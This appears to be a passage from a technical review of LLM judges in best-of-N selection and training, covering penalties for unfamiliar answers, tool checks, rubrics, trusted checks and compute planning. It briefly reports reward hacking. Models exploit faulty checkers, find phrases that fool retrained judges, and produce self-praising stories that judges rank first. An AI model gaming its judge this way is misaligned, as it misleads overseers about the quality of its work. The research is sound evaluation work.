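Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and ranked them with the reward model OASST. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so the other two sets test whether it works on unfamiliar questions.

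| | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, judge alone | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K, judge with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| GSM8K, penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500, judge alone | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500, judge with penalty | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| MATH-500, penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, judge alone | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BigBench-Hard, judge with penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
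| BigBench-Hard, penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the peak. On the other two sets, ignoring the judge and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, which mainly shows how bad the judge was there. Many BigBench-Hard questions offer only a few options, so 1.7% is far below what guessing would score, and the judge was probably choosing answers in the wrong format. In one of the paper's GSM8K examples, the answer the judge ranked first among 1,000 was wrong and omitted the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. Some of the improvement may therefore come from preferring the usual format.

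The method suits tasks where a good answer looks ordinary. Yu and colleagues didn't test it on writing, and in fiction it could reject the most original story in the pool. It also can't correct a bias that affects ordinary answers, such as a preference for stories that are somewhat too long.

### Splitting a judgement into checkable parts

Some parts of an open-ended task have definite answers. A program can check whether a business plan's budget adds up, and a search tool can check whether the competitors named in the plan exist. The judge then only has to assess the rest.

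*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) applies this division to mathematics. A small model turns the calculations in a solution into code, a program runs the code, and the system discards solutions whose calculations fail. The model then scores the rest. In effect, the final score is f · r, where f is 1 if the solution passes the tool check and 0 if it fails, and r is the model's score. With this method and repeated sampling, a Llama model with one billion parameters outscored one with eight billion on MATH. The method helps because code replaces the small model's own checks of the arithmetic, which became much less accurate as the sums got longer.

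A partial check can help a lot even if it doesn't measure overall quality. If a generator is right 20% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the precision ceiling is 69%. Adding a filter that removes half of the wrong answers and no correct ones doubles the odds that an accepted answer is correct, which raises the ceiling to 82%. This assumes that the judge accepts no more than 10% of the remaining wrong answers. If the filter removes only wrong answers that the judge would have rejected, the ceiling stays at 69%.

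When no program can check a quality, a developer can replace a vague question with a list of narrower ones. "Is this a good plan?" might become "Does it say who will buy the product?" and "Does it explain why they would switch from what they use now?" Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checklist judge was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models, but training with it produced better generators. Narrow questions can still be hard to judge. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85% accuracy, where guessing would score about 50%.

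Bad scores need different remedies depending on whether the judge misapplied a criterion or the criterion itself was wrong. Suppose a rubric for stories awards a point for sensory detail in every scene. If the judge gives the point to a scene with no sensory detail, a stronger judge or clearer wording would help. If the stories have the detail but readers find them overwritten, a stronger judge will only apply the flawed criterion more consistently.

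Two tests can distinguish these problems. First, people mark some answers using the rubric. If their marks differ from the judge's, the judge is misapplying the criteria. Other people then choose between answers without seeing the rubric. If they often prefer the answer with fewer points, even when people did the marking, the rubric itself is wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics failed a version of the second test that used models in place of people. Writing rubrics with a good answer at hand seems to help. Gupta and Joshi report that models trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 for models trained on rubrics written with them.

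### Buying a few trusted checks

A few reliable checks can help more than many extra verdicts from the same judge. Training a model on its own majority votes tends to collapse, but Gupta and Joshi describe several inexpensive ways to prevent this. In one study, researchers trained a model on its majority answer only if that answer passed a Lean proof check. For three models, this worked about as well as training on the true answers. One averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, against 35.56 with the true answers. In another study, buying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse if the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not if they chose at random.

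Even a poor check can help if it comes from a different source. When one tool-based check accepted an answer, that answer was correct only 25% to 39% of the time. Using the check to adjust the weight of each vote still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using it to discard answers made results worse.

Occasional exact checks are less effective once a model has found an error it can exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using an exact checker every ten steps made a stall temporary rather than permanent. Preventing a collapse took an exact check every two steps, and even then the model kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded.

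Retraining the judge on its known mistakes has similar limits. In another study in the review, retraining cut the average number of wrong acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. But a new search found other phrases that the retrained judges accepted in 9% to 31% of cases.

For writing, the trusted check is usually a person, who is most useful for choosing among the outputs the judge ranks highest. In the earlier example, where the judge's random errors vary as much as quality does, the story it ranks first out of 64 is about 1.7 points above average. If a reader with perfect judgement chooses from the judge's top four, the result is about 2.1 points above average, close to the 2.3 that reader would get by assessing all 64. Real readers also make mistakes, but they would easily reject a story that ranked first because it contained praise for itself.

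### Planning with a small labelled pilot

All these remedies compete for the same compute. Iyengar's SPLIT, published in October 2026, sets how many answers to draw, which models should write them and how much judging to do. It starts with a pilot, typically 8 to 64 answers per practice problem, with each answer labeled by whether it is correct and whether the verifier accepted it.

SPLIT uses the pilot to estimate how solve rates vary across problems, how often the verifier errs, whether it repeats its errors when asked again, and whether different generators fail on the same problems. It then uses the success formula to predict the result of every configuration the budget allows and picks the best. Iyengar tested it by running the pilot on half of a benchmark's problems and applying the plan to the other half. In each setting, a version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the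 best configuration in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison fell short by at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because small budgets didn't cover even one answer from the 70-billion-parameter model. With those budgets, SPLIT generated three answers with the eight-billion-parameter model instead. Always asking for nine verdicts lost 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA, while always asking for one lost 0.1 and 2.6. For a coding agent, SPLIT used no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two and a stricter one with four or more.

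The plan can be good even when the forecasts are poor, because SPLIT only has to rank the configurations. If every forecast is ten points too high, the best configuration still comes first. In the MATH experiment, which used a simulated verifier, the largest forecasting error averaged 11.1 points, but the chosen plan lost only 0.54 points.

Assuming that errors are independent is more damaging. For one pair of generators on MATH, that assumption led to a forecast of a five-point gain from mixing their answers, but the real gain was 1.6 points because the two generators tended to fail on the same problems. Using one average error rate for the judges on all problems also gave poor forecasts, because the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question. On GPQA with 64 samples, nine verdicts were forecast to add 10.0 points but added 4.8. Using each pilot problem's own rates gave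 a forecast of 4.6.

SPLIT assumes that later problems and generators resemble those in the pilot, and a pilot with older, weaker systems gave bad forecasts. All its tests used tasks with right and wrong answers. For open-ended work, somebody would have to define success, for instance as readers preferring the selected answer to an ordinary one, and pay for labels based on that definition.

### A procedure for open-ended work

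Suppose a developer wants to use best-of-N for short stories, with a budget for about a thousand human comparisons. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Collect 400 prompts like those users will send, and set half aside. For each of the other 200, generate a pool of 64 stories and one extra story for comparison, and let the judge score the pool.
2. Measure the judge on pairs of these stories, not on a public benchmark. Include pairs of a top-scoring story and an average one, because selection depends most on the top scores. Two readers should compare some of the same pairs, to show how much agreement is possible.
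3. Plot human ratings against N. Readers compare the story that the judge would pick at each N with the extra story for that prompt, without knowing which is which. The win rate should be close to 50% when N is 1, which is a useful check on the set-up.
4. Choose the smallest N whose win rate is about as good as the best, and test it on the 200 prompts set aside.

The third step needs fewer ratings than it seems to. If the stories are in random order, the judge's choice changes only when a new story outscores all the earlier ones. Sarkar and Baichoo point out that the kth story does this with probability 1/k. A pool of 64 therefore has an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/64 ≈ 4.7 different winners, so the whole curve takes about 950 reader comparisons instead of 12,800. The final test adds 200, and the second step needs a few more.

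The separate test matters because the N that scores best on a noisy curve does so partly by luck. Sarkar and Baichoo guarantee every point on the curve, but doing that here would probably take far more stories, since their study needed 79,133 answers for 100 questions. With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is small enough to notice a fall from 65% to 45% but not one from 65% to 60%.

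The judge that selects the stories shouldn't also measure the improvement, because its score for the winner rises with N even when the stories get worse. A second judge from another company is better but not independent, as Kohli's results show, so people should make at least the final comparison. A second judge can still help spot problems between rounds of human ratings, especially if the two judges start to disagree about the winners.

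The same procedure works for training, with training steps in place of N. Readers compare stories from each saved version of the model with stories from the original, and the developer keeps the version readers like best, even if the judge scores later versions higher. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to catch a smaller share of a stronger generator's mistakes, so the developer also has to measure the judge again as the model changes.
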